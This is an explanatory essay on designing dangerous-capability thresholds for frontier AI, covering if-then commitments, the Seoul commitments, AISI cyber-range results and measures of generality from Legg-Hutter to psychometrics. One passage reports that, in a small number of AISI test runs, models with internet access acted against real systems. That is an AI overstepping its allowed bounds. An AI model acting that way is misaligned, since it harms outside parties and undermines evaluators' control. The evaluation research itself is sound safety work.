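# Environment-relative generality and the design of dangerous-capability thresholds

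## What a capability threshold is, and why its environment matters

A capability threshold is a described level of capability at which an AI developer or a law requires more safeguards or a halt. A company might decide that once a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until users can no longer get that guidance out of it. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks set out how developers will manage the risks of more capable models, usually with thresholds of this kind. Most of the practice is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions, including California, have begun to make parts of it legally required.

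The thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. These skills come from training on very large amounts of data, and developers don't program them one at a time. Developers therefore have to test a finished model to learn what it can do, including things nobody set out to teach it.

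A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of this sort aimed at a particular serious harm. Some evaluations are sets of written questions about biology or chemistry. Others are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, or cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks. In a few, people attempt a task with or without the model's help. A high score alone does not show that a model is dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Musheno therefore wants evaluators to state who the actor is, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes and which physical obstacles remain.

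### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a rule that ties a test result to a safeguard. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or even development until they are ready.

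Karnofsky's worked example begins with a "tripwire", a capability that brings the obligation into force. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has this ability, its developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes it refuse such requests. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep the model.

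Part of the appeal of capability thresholds is political, because people who think the capability is imminent and people who think it may never arrive can agree to the same rule. The first group expects the rule to require safeguards soon, while the second expects it to require little more than testing.

It is hard to test whether the "if" condition has been met. Ideally, Karnofsky writes, one would recruit determined people with no relevant training, give them basic equipment and the model, have them try to make and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can run weaker versions, such as laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert stand in for the model over a chat channel, to find out where novices get stuck. The cheapest option,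 and the usual one when Karnofsky wrote, is a set of questions much easier than the real task.

A model that fails easy tests is probably far from the tripwire, but a model that passes them may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar response in 2025, when several developers reported early warning signs, or said they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

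### The Seoul commitments

A few companies had such policies by early 2024, including OpenAI, which had adopted one in 2023. The general promise to set thresholds came on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

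In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, full text archived by AGORA), the signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models were to breaching them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that, as the Seoul meeting closed, 27 nations made a looser promise to work on shared risk thresholds.

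The commitments let a company define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, "deployment contexts" or other factors, provided that someone could assess whether a threshold had been breached. This latitude matters because two quite different things are called thresholds. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of a harm, for example by capping the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than a thousand people.

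The Seoul text refers to intolerable risk, but the frameworks that companies later wrote rely mostly on capability, which is easier to test. They therefore use capability as a proxy for risk, and how good a proxy it is depends on what lies between the model and the harm.

### Terms for what lies between a model and a harm

An environment is a task plus the tools, time, budget, other people and defences present when someone attempts it. Human attackers depend on their environment as much as models do. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes how testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA got a first foothold in two organisations. Defenders at one, a water utility, quickly shut them out, while staff at the other, a government body, failed to act on the alerts.

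A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked models as attackers without a scaffold, and adding a simple one eliminated the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test by prompting, scaffolding or further training. It can range from asking a chemistry question once, in plain words, to having experienced researchers spend several weeks improving the prompts and retraining the model. For thresholds, capability should mean what a system can achieve in a stated class of environments with serious elicitation.

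A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, with which resources and against which defences. For example, an amateur with moderate funds and basic equipment might try to produce a known pathogen with only an AI model as an adviser. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) makes a plausible threat model the first requirement for any tripwire, and notes that companies had so far published their tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them.

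Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success from using the AI system, measured against a baseline without it. In a study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The size of that increase depends on how many people would have succeeded with the internet alone. The same odds ratio would raise a 1% success rate to between 4% and 5%, and a 50% rate to more than 80%. The same piece cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing a multistage procedure. Writing a protocol and carrying one out in a laboratory are different environments, and evidence of uplift in the first does not carry over to the second.

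### The missing half of the sentence

Suppose a threshold is defined as "the model can carry out cyberattacks". In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The exercise took 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, the first to finish the exercise, did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

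It is unclear from this test whether the model had crossed the threshold. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. But the practice network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. A company whose staff watch their network might have caught it at an early step, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at the cap, so a higher limit might have produced a better result.

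The claim that a model "can carry out cyberattacks" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the environment. If it means "in at least one environment", the threshold is far too low, since even the weak models of 2024 could complete a few beginner's exercises. Reading it as "in every environment" sets the threshold so high that no model or human team would ever reach it. Any useful threshold lies somewhere between these two readings, and the wording doesn't specify where.

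People can say "she can swim" without specifying the water because speaker and listener have roughly the same water in mind. But a developer, an outside evaluator and a regulator who read the same threshold may each picture a different environment, such as a practice exercise, a hospital's network or a bank's.

Better models do not remove the problem. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is evidence against reading the April caveat as a sign that models would fail against serious defences. But Zero Energy was still only one environment. *AI models crack AISI's hardened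 cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that it had automated defences but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion, and no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Whether a model meets a threshold also depends on the time allowed. On the same network and with the same goal, the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. If the threshold had required success within a day, only GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have met it.

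A difficulty label doesn't specify the environment either. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the challenges graded easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. Since it did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, the graders' idea of difficulty did not quite match what made a challenge difficult for this model.

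The term "generally capable" has the same gap. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as models that perform "a wide variety of tasks" and match or exceed the most advanced models, but they didn't name the tasks. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues described leading systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Two tests that could both be called "general" would have ranked those systems quite differently if one consisted mostly of mathematics and the other mostly of pictures.

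Anyone who sets a capability threshold has to choose the environments in which to define capability. The same model may give little help to a novice without a laboratory and a good deal to a state programme that already has one, so the choice depends on whose actions the threshold is meant to guard against.

Measuring capability in a realistic environment can be dangerous. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the models used it to act against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. These controls make testing safer, but they may also make the test environment less like a real attacker's.

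The trigger is the result that should set off action. It could be a single success, a success rate, or a failure to rule the capability out. Even if people agreed on the trigger, they would still have to decide what the action should be. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that experts did not agree on which measures companies should take after a breach.

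## Generality as performance across a chosen set of environments

Generality is how widely a system performs well, so measuring it requires a list of environments and a way to combine the results. The usual way is a weighted average. Each environment gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system's performance in each environment is multiplied by that environment's weight, and the sum of these products is the system's score. The list and its weights together make up an environment distribution.

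Two imaginary models show how much the weights matter. The table gives each model's success rate in four environments, along with two possible sets of weights.

| Environment | Model A | Model B | Office-heavy weights | Risk-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Attacking undefended software | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Attacking defended networks | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
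| Laboratory troubleshooting | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With the office-heavy weights, A scores 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.715, and B scores 0.545. With the risk-heavy weights, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.40. An employer choosing office software and a regulator worried about attacks could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about which model is more general.

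If one way of weighting the environments were correct for every purpose, generality would be a property of the model alone, like its size.

### Weighting environments by their simplicity

The best-known attempt to find such weights comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned that phrase into a formula:

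Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from the history of what the agent has seen and done.
- μ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward for guessing the number of heads. Since the environment hands out the reward, it also fixes the goal.
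- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. The total can never exceed 1.
- E is the set of all environments that obey this limit and that a computer could in principle simulate.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A trillion random digits have no such shortcut.
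- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

E contains infinitely many environments, so equal weights are impossible. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and predicts 58. An intelligent agent should make the simple guess, and with these weights it scores higher on average when it does.

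*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting them. This objection has practical importance for capability thresholds, because an environment's simplicity has little to do with the harm someone could do in it. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, has very low universal intelligence, because it can do nothing else and chess carries little weight, since it takes a fairly long program to describe. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. That ranking is sensible as a judgment of generality, but a system that could only break into hospital networks would also score close to zero, even though a regulator would want to know about it.

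Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. K is the length of a program, so it also depends on the choice of programming language or, in the theory, of the "reference machine" that runs the program. Changing the machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians often treat such a difference as negligible, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

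Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible Υ on the reference machine for which it is designed. They defined an environment in which the first action AIXI takes brings zero reward forever, while any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. They then chose weights that put, say, 99% on this environment and share the other 1% among all the rest. With these weights, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as one likes to the top of the scale.

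These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Their result does not rule out that all sensible machines would produce similar rankings, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a sensible machine. One could require that programs for it translate easily into programs for some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The weights in Υ therefore rest on human judgement, much as the weights in the table do.

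### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorem

Giving every possible problem equal weight makes all systems equally good. David Wolpert and others developed this result, the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. Equal weights may still look like the neutral choice when the list of problems is finite.

For example, three closed boxes each contain either a coin or nothing, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. A player opens two boxes and has to guess what is in the third. Whatever the player has seen, the third box holds a coin in one of the two remaining arrangements, so no method of guessing beats any other. Experience doesn't help because for every arrangement in which a pattern continues, there is another in which it breaks.

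Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the general version for search algorithms, which look for good values of an unknown function f by checking one point after another. An algorithm 𝒜 that checks m points has expected performance E(Φ | f, m, 𝒜), where Φ is any measure of performance based on the values found. The theorem is that the sum of this expected performance over all possible functions f is the same for every 𝒜. So when the aim is to find low points, an algorithm that looks for them does no better, on average over all functions, than one that looks for high points.

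Some writers have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that general intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it weights environments unequally. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) went further in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, proving that some algorithms do better than others on average when simpler problems get more weight.

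The equal-weights assumption also describes the world poorly. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, equally weighted functions produce the no-free-lunch result only if the list of functions is closed under permutation, meaning that if a function is on the list, so is every function made by shuffling its values among its points. Practical problems are unlikely to meet that condition. For example, a list of realistic search problems could include a map of heights in a mountain range, but it would not include maps with the same heights scattered at random.

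Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data sets from very different fields tend to follow simple patterns, and that neural networks tend to learn such patterns. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The images had none of the spatial structure that such networks are built to use, but the networks still learned patterns that held up on new cases, well enough for the researchers to prove mathematical limits on the networks' error.

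Wolpert accepts that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but replies that this fact alone is not enough to choose an algorithm. For every non-uniform distribution that favours a given algorithm, there is another that counts against it. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it is used on. On this view, Lattimore and Hutter assumed a distribution that favours simplicity and showed what follows from it, which does not refute the theorem.

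Wolpert and Goldblum and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Goldblum and colleagues give good reason to think that one system can do well across most of the problems people actually have, and the recent history of AI supports them. Wolpert's point is that even this success depends on the distribution of problems in the real world. But there is no single real-world distribution for judging danger. Office workers and intruders both give models real tasks, and those tasks should be weighted differently when judging danger.

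### Intelligence within a scope

If no universal list of environments is available, one can choose a list, state it, and measure performance within it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) takes this approach. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. Because the definition depends on the scope, a system can be highly intelligent over one scope and very poor over another.

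Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a tester could combine their results into a single score for general fitness. But even a person with a high score could not cope with the surface of Venus, because human bodies are general only relative to the places where humans live.

Human minds have similar limits. People can find a route close to the shortest one through a few points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They solve shape-fitting puzzles easily in two dimensions, with much more difficulty in three, and hardly at all in four. Chollet concludes that AI researchers should measure machines against the range of tasks humans can do, and that it is a mistake to use a single absolute scale like the one Legg and Hutter proposed.

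This definition does not quite suit capability thresholds. Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns, and deliberately gives no credit for skill gained from huge amounts of training data. But a cyberattack does the same harm whether or not the attacking model learned efficiently. Learning still matters in one respect, because a model that fails on its first day in an environment may succeed after a week of practice there.

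A single word can also set the scope of a definition. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that humans are truly general. They want to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can fill gaps where humans have no skill. The word "important" has the same role as the weights in the table, so nobody can tell whether a system meets the definition until someone decides which tasks are important.

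### How fragile is a claim of generality?

In the framework of *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), the claim that a system is an AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker names a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computing time. The paper proves that the distribution matters by considering a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system passes or fails depending on which task has all the weight.

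Majumdar uses two summaries of performance. The mean functional is the weighted average from the start of this discussion. The tail functional allows a share of failures, δ, and is the highest score that the system reaches or exceeds on at least 1 − δ of the weight. Suppose δ is 0.2 and we use the office-heavy weights. Model A reaches 0.70 in office work and against undefended software, which together carry 0.8 of the weight, so its tail score is 0.70. A tail score is useful to someone who needs reliability, because excellent results in one environment cannot make up for poor results in too many others.

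Majumdar then argues that generality is fragile because of "cliff sets". A cliff set is a group of tasks on which the system falls below the required score and which a small change in the distribution can introduce. Majumdar claims that arbitrarily small changes can therefore destroy a system's generality, and that making the system larger does not remove the problem.

Testing this claim requires a measure of change. Majumdar uses the total variation distance, which for a finite list is the amount of weight needed to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For example, moving 0.02 of weight from office work to defended networks produces a distance of 0.02.

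Generality measured by the mean is not fragile in this sense. A change of distance d moves a total weight of d from some environments to others. When all scores lie between 0 and 1, removing that weight lowers the system's mean by at most d, and adding it elsewhere cannot lower the mean. The mean can therefore fall by at most d, and the same reasoning limits any rise to d. The limit is tighter when the system's scores are close together, because the mean can move by at most d times the gap between its best and worst scores. For Model A that gap is 0.85, so moving 0.02 of weight can change its mean by at most 0.017.

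A small change in the weights changes the score only slightly, but it can reverse a yes-or-no verdict if the score is close to the cut-off. Suppose a developer calls a model "general" if its mean is at least 0.70. Model A passes with 0.715 under the office-heavy weights. After 0.02 of weight moves from office work to defended networks, its mean is 0.698 and it fails. If the cut-off were 0.50, A would fail only after more than a quarter of the total weight moved the same way.

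A small shift in weight can cause a large drop in a tail score. After the same shift of 0.02, the environments in which A reaches 0.70 carry only 0.78 of the weight, less than the required 0.8. A's next score down is 0.10, so its tail score drops from 0.70 to 0.10. Model B's drops only from 0.50 to 0.40, which puts B ahead. A far smaller shift would have had the same effect, because the environments in which A reaches 0.70 carried exactly 0.8 of the weight to begin with.

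Majumdar's fragility theorem concerns a verdict of this tail type, in which the system must reach a given score on at least 1 − δ of the weight. The proof moves weight onto a task that the system fails, and it works only if the weight moved is larger than δ. If the rule allows failure on 10% of the weight, the proof needs a shift of more than 10%, which is not "arbitrarily small". The shift needed to make a particular system fail the test depends on its margin, meaning how much more weight it could fail on and still pass. A system that already fails on 9% fails the test after a shift of just over one percentage point, while a system that fails on 2% can absorb a shift of eight points. Only a system with no margin is as fragile as Majumdar claims. Under a rule that tolerates no failures, every passing system would have no margin.

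A developer who reports only that a model is "below the threshold" omits the number outsiders need most, the distance between the score and the cut-off. Large shifts in environment may be a greater worry than small ones. Going from the office-heavy to the risk-heavy weights, which are 0.7 apart, cuts A's mean by 0.515. If a test consists of practice exercises while attackers face defended networks, the change in environment may be closer to 0.7 than to 0.02, and the mean can change a great deal even if it changes smoothly.

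Majumdar also argues that no computer program can reliably decide whether a system is an AGI by examining its code. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, the result that no program can correctly decide any non-trivial question about what other programs do. But the theorem covers programs with no limit on their running time. When the list of environments is finite and every attempt has a time limit, an evaluator can run the system in each environment and record how often it succeeds.

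### More general whatever the weights

Some people find it hard to believe that generality depends on how environments are weighted, and they point to humans and chimpanzees. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, build dams, prove theorems and send probes to other planets, although evolution didn't prepare them for any of these things. It seems absurd to say that humans are more general than chimpanzees only under certain weights.

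The usual explanation is that tasks which look different have a lot in common. Captaining a ship and forging a sword both require planning in stages and correcting errors, so a brain that improves at these skills improves at both tasks. People who hold this view can admit that humans are not perfectly general. One can always invent a task that only one agent can do, such as opening a safe when nobody else knows the combination, but being able to do it does not make that agent as general as everyone else.

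Part of this view still holds mathematically. If one system does at least as well as another in every environment on a list, and better in some, then no choice of weights can rank it lower. A Model C that scored 0.95, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.40 in the four environments of the table would beat both A and B in all four, so the employer and the regulator would both call it the most general of the three. Humans come close to having this kind of lead over chimpanzees if the list consists of intellectual tasks that people care about. "More general" is a reasonable name for a lead across such a broad list.

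The lead still depends on which environments are on the list. Leike and Hutter proved that over all computable environments, no agent beats another in this way. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards the choice it makes at some point and punishes the alternatives, so every rival loses somewhere. On realistic lists, many comparisons are like the one between A and B, where each model leads in some environments. Majumdar shows that requiring a good average under every possible set of weights amounts to judging a system by its worst environment alone, which would give A a score of 0.05 and B a score of 0.35.

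We can also keep the explanation in terms of shared skills, as a testable claim. If many tasks depend on the same underlying abilities, then success in some environments is evidence of success in others. Psychologists find a similar pattern in human test scores and summarise it as a general factor, and the work by Goldblum and colleagues gives some reason to expect it in machines. Where the pattern holds, a developer whose new model improves broadly should suspect that it has also improved at dangerous tasks it was never trained to do. But the strength of the link varies, and Model A's results in office work would be a badly misleading guide to its ability to attack a defended network.

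Knowing that a system is clearly more general than others is not enough to determine whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Humans are more general than chimpanzees, but most humans could not break into a well-defended network. Model C outperforms A and B in every environment, but its success rate against defended networks is still only 0.45. Whether that rate is too high depends on what an attacker could do with it, which cannot be determined by comparing C with other models.

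## How psychometrics measures general ability

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental abilities and traits with tests. Psychologists have used it to study general ability in humans for more than a century, mostly by comparing people with one another. Some researchers now apply the same methods to AI, treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions) as a test.

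### The g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human test scores at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

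Factor analysis tries to explain such correlations with a few unseen quantities, called factors. With a single general factor, g, it assumes that

xᵢ = λᵢ × g + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's score on test i, g is the person's position on the factor, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck. The loading, λᵢ, measures how strongly scores on the test are related to the factor. If the scores and the factor are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so the analyst looks for loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. For example, if every pair of tests correlates at 0.49, a loading of 0.7 on each test fits perfectly, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The factor then accounts for 49% of the variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ) in each test. In real human data, g accounts for 40% to 50% of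 the variance.

Every step relies on differences between people, so one person's ten scores contain no correlations to analyse. If everyone gained 20 points on every test, the correlations and g's share of the variance would stay the same, although everyone would be more able. A person's g score shows where they stand relative to the others tested. It doesn't measure how broad their abilities are, and a population with a strong g factor can still include some narrow specialists.

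The factor also depends on the battery, the set of tests people take, though less in humans than one might expect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which g factors from independently built batteries correlated above 0.95 with one another, and other work in which g predicted job performance, education and health. Psychologists still disagree about what produces g. It could come from a single mental capacity, or from each test drawing on many small processes, some of which other tests also use.

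### Item response theory

Factor analysis usually starts from scores on whole tests. Item response theory deals with single questions, or items, and separates how able the test takers are from how hard the questions were. Older methods had no clear way to do this, as *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021) points out. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

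P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the test taker's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A test taker with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, one with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance, and one with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances for abilities of 2 and 0 would be 62% and 38%, and the question would separate strong test takers from weak ones much less well.

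The analyst estimates abilities and difficulties together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. But the formula contains only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change its predictions. Analysts often fix the scale by setting the group's average ability to 0, so an ability of 2 means little unless you know who else took the test.

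### Whether a score means the same for people and models

A test has measurement invariance if test takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ), where X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait the test should measure, and F for the distribution of answers. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a maths test taken by native English speakers and English learners. A long word problem may be harder for the learners even when they know the maths equally well. Psychologists call this differential item functioning and may remove the question.

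Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that nobody should read a model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait without first checking for invariance. Test designers choose and calibrate their questions using human answers. Among humans, a high score on a bar exam goes with many skills that the exam doesn't test, such as knowing not to invent a case. A model can score high without having those skills. A judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI had generated. The same doubt applies to any definition of AGI that relies on a battery of human cognitive abilities.

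Much of the direct evidence comes from personality and attitude tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models tended to agree both with statements expressing a trait and with statements expressing its opposite. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and some ran in the opposite direction. These results provide little evidence about tests of skill, because a model can't get a difficult sum right just by tending to agree.

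Skill tests also have invariance problems. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how hard the same questions are for models in English and in other languages. On average, 48% of the questions in a school maths benchmark and 32% of those in MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. For those questions, the shift could change the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. Translation changes the setting but not the underlying problem, so this is a fairly pure case of capability depending on the environment. An evaluator who tests dangerous knowledge only in English should be cautious about inferring what the model can do in another language, such as Swahili.

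Invariance can also fail between two models. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Law therefore counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average, so a developer could raise a model's score considerably by giving it extra training in law, without making it more generally able.

### A measure of generality for a single agent

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, wanted a measure that does not depend on who else took the test. They begin with a scale of difficulty, which might count the odours a rat has to remember, and plot the agent's success rate ψ(h) at each difficulty h. They then calculate four quantities:

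- Capability, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, is the area under the curve.
- The moment, M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, is larger when more of the agent's successes are on difficult tasks.
- Spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²), is 0 when the agent always succeeds up to some difficulty and always fails beyond it.
- Generality, Γ = 1/S, is higher when success falls more sharply.

Consider two agents tested at five levels of difficulty. Each level is one unit wide, so the scale runs from 0 to 5.

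| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both agents have an average success rate of 0.5 and a capability of 2.5. We calculate the moment, M, by multiplying each success rate by the midpoint of its level and adding the results. For Steep, M = 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 3.25. Its spread is √(6.5 − 6.25) = 0.5, and its generality is 2. For Flat, M = 0.5 × (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5 + 4.5) = 6.25. Its spread is √(12.5 − 6.25) = 2.5, and its generality is 0.4.

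The steeper curve counts as more general because an agent that solves every task up to a given difficulty can't be neglecting any kind of task within that range. Flat fails half of even the easiest tasks, so its results must depend on something other than difficulty. It might solve every problem involving numbers and none involving words, or it might be guessing. Steep's behaviour is also easier to predict, because a task's difficulty is a good guide to whether Steep will succeed.

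But Flat may be the bigger worry for a capability threshold. If a serious attack requires a level 5 task, Steep always fails at it, while Flat succeeds half the time despite having only a fifth of Steep's generality.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, animals and machines, using a normalised version of generality that runs from −1 to 1, in which a completely flat curve scores 0. They gave 496 people 23 mazes. The average generality was 0.31, and about 13% of participants had negative values, meaning they did worse on easier mazes. Factor analysis showed no strong general factor in these results, yet some participants were very general, so the metric and the g factor measure different things.

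One test asked 48 people and 12 computer programs to complete series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but had lower generality than most of the humans. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed on easy series that followed other rules. In another test, ten rats had to tell new odours from ones they had already smelled, and the number of odours to remember hardly predicted whether a rat would succeed. In an object-recognition task, humans scored highest on both capability and generality, ahead of macaques and six types of neural network, though the task covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

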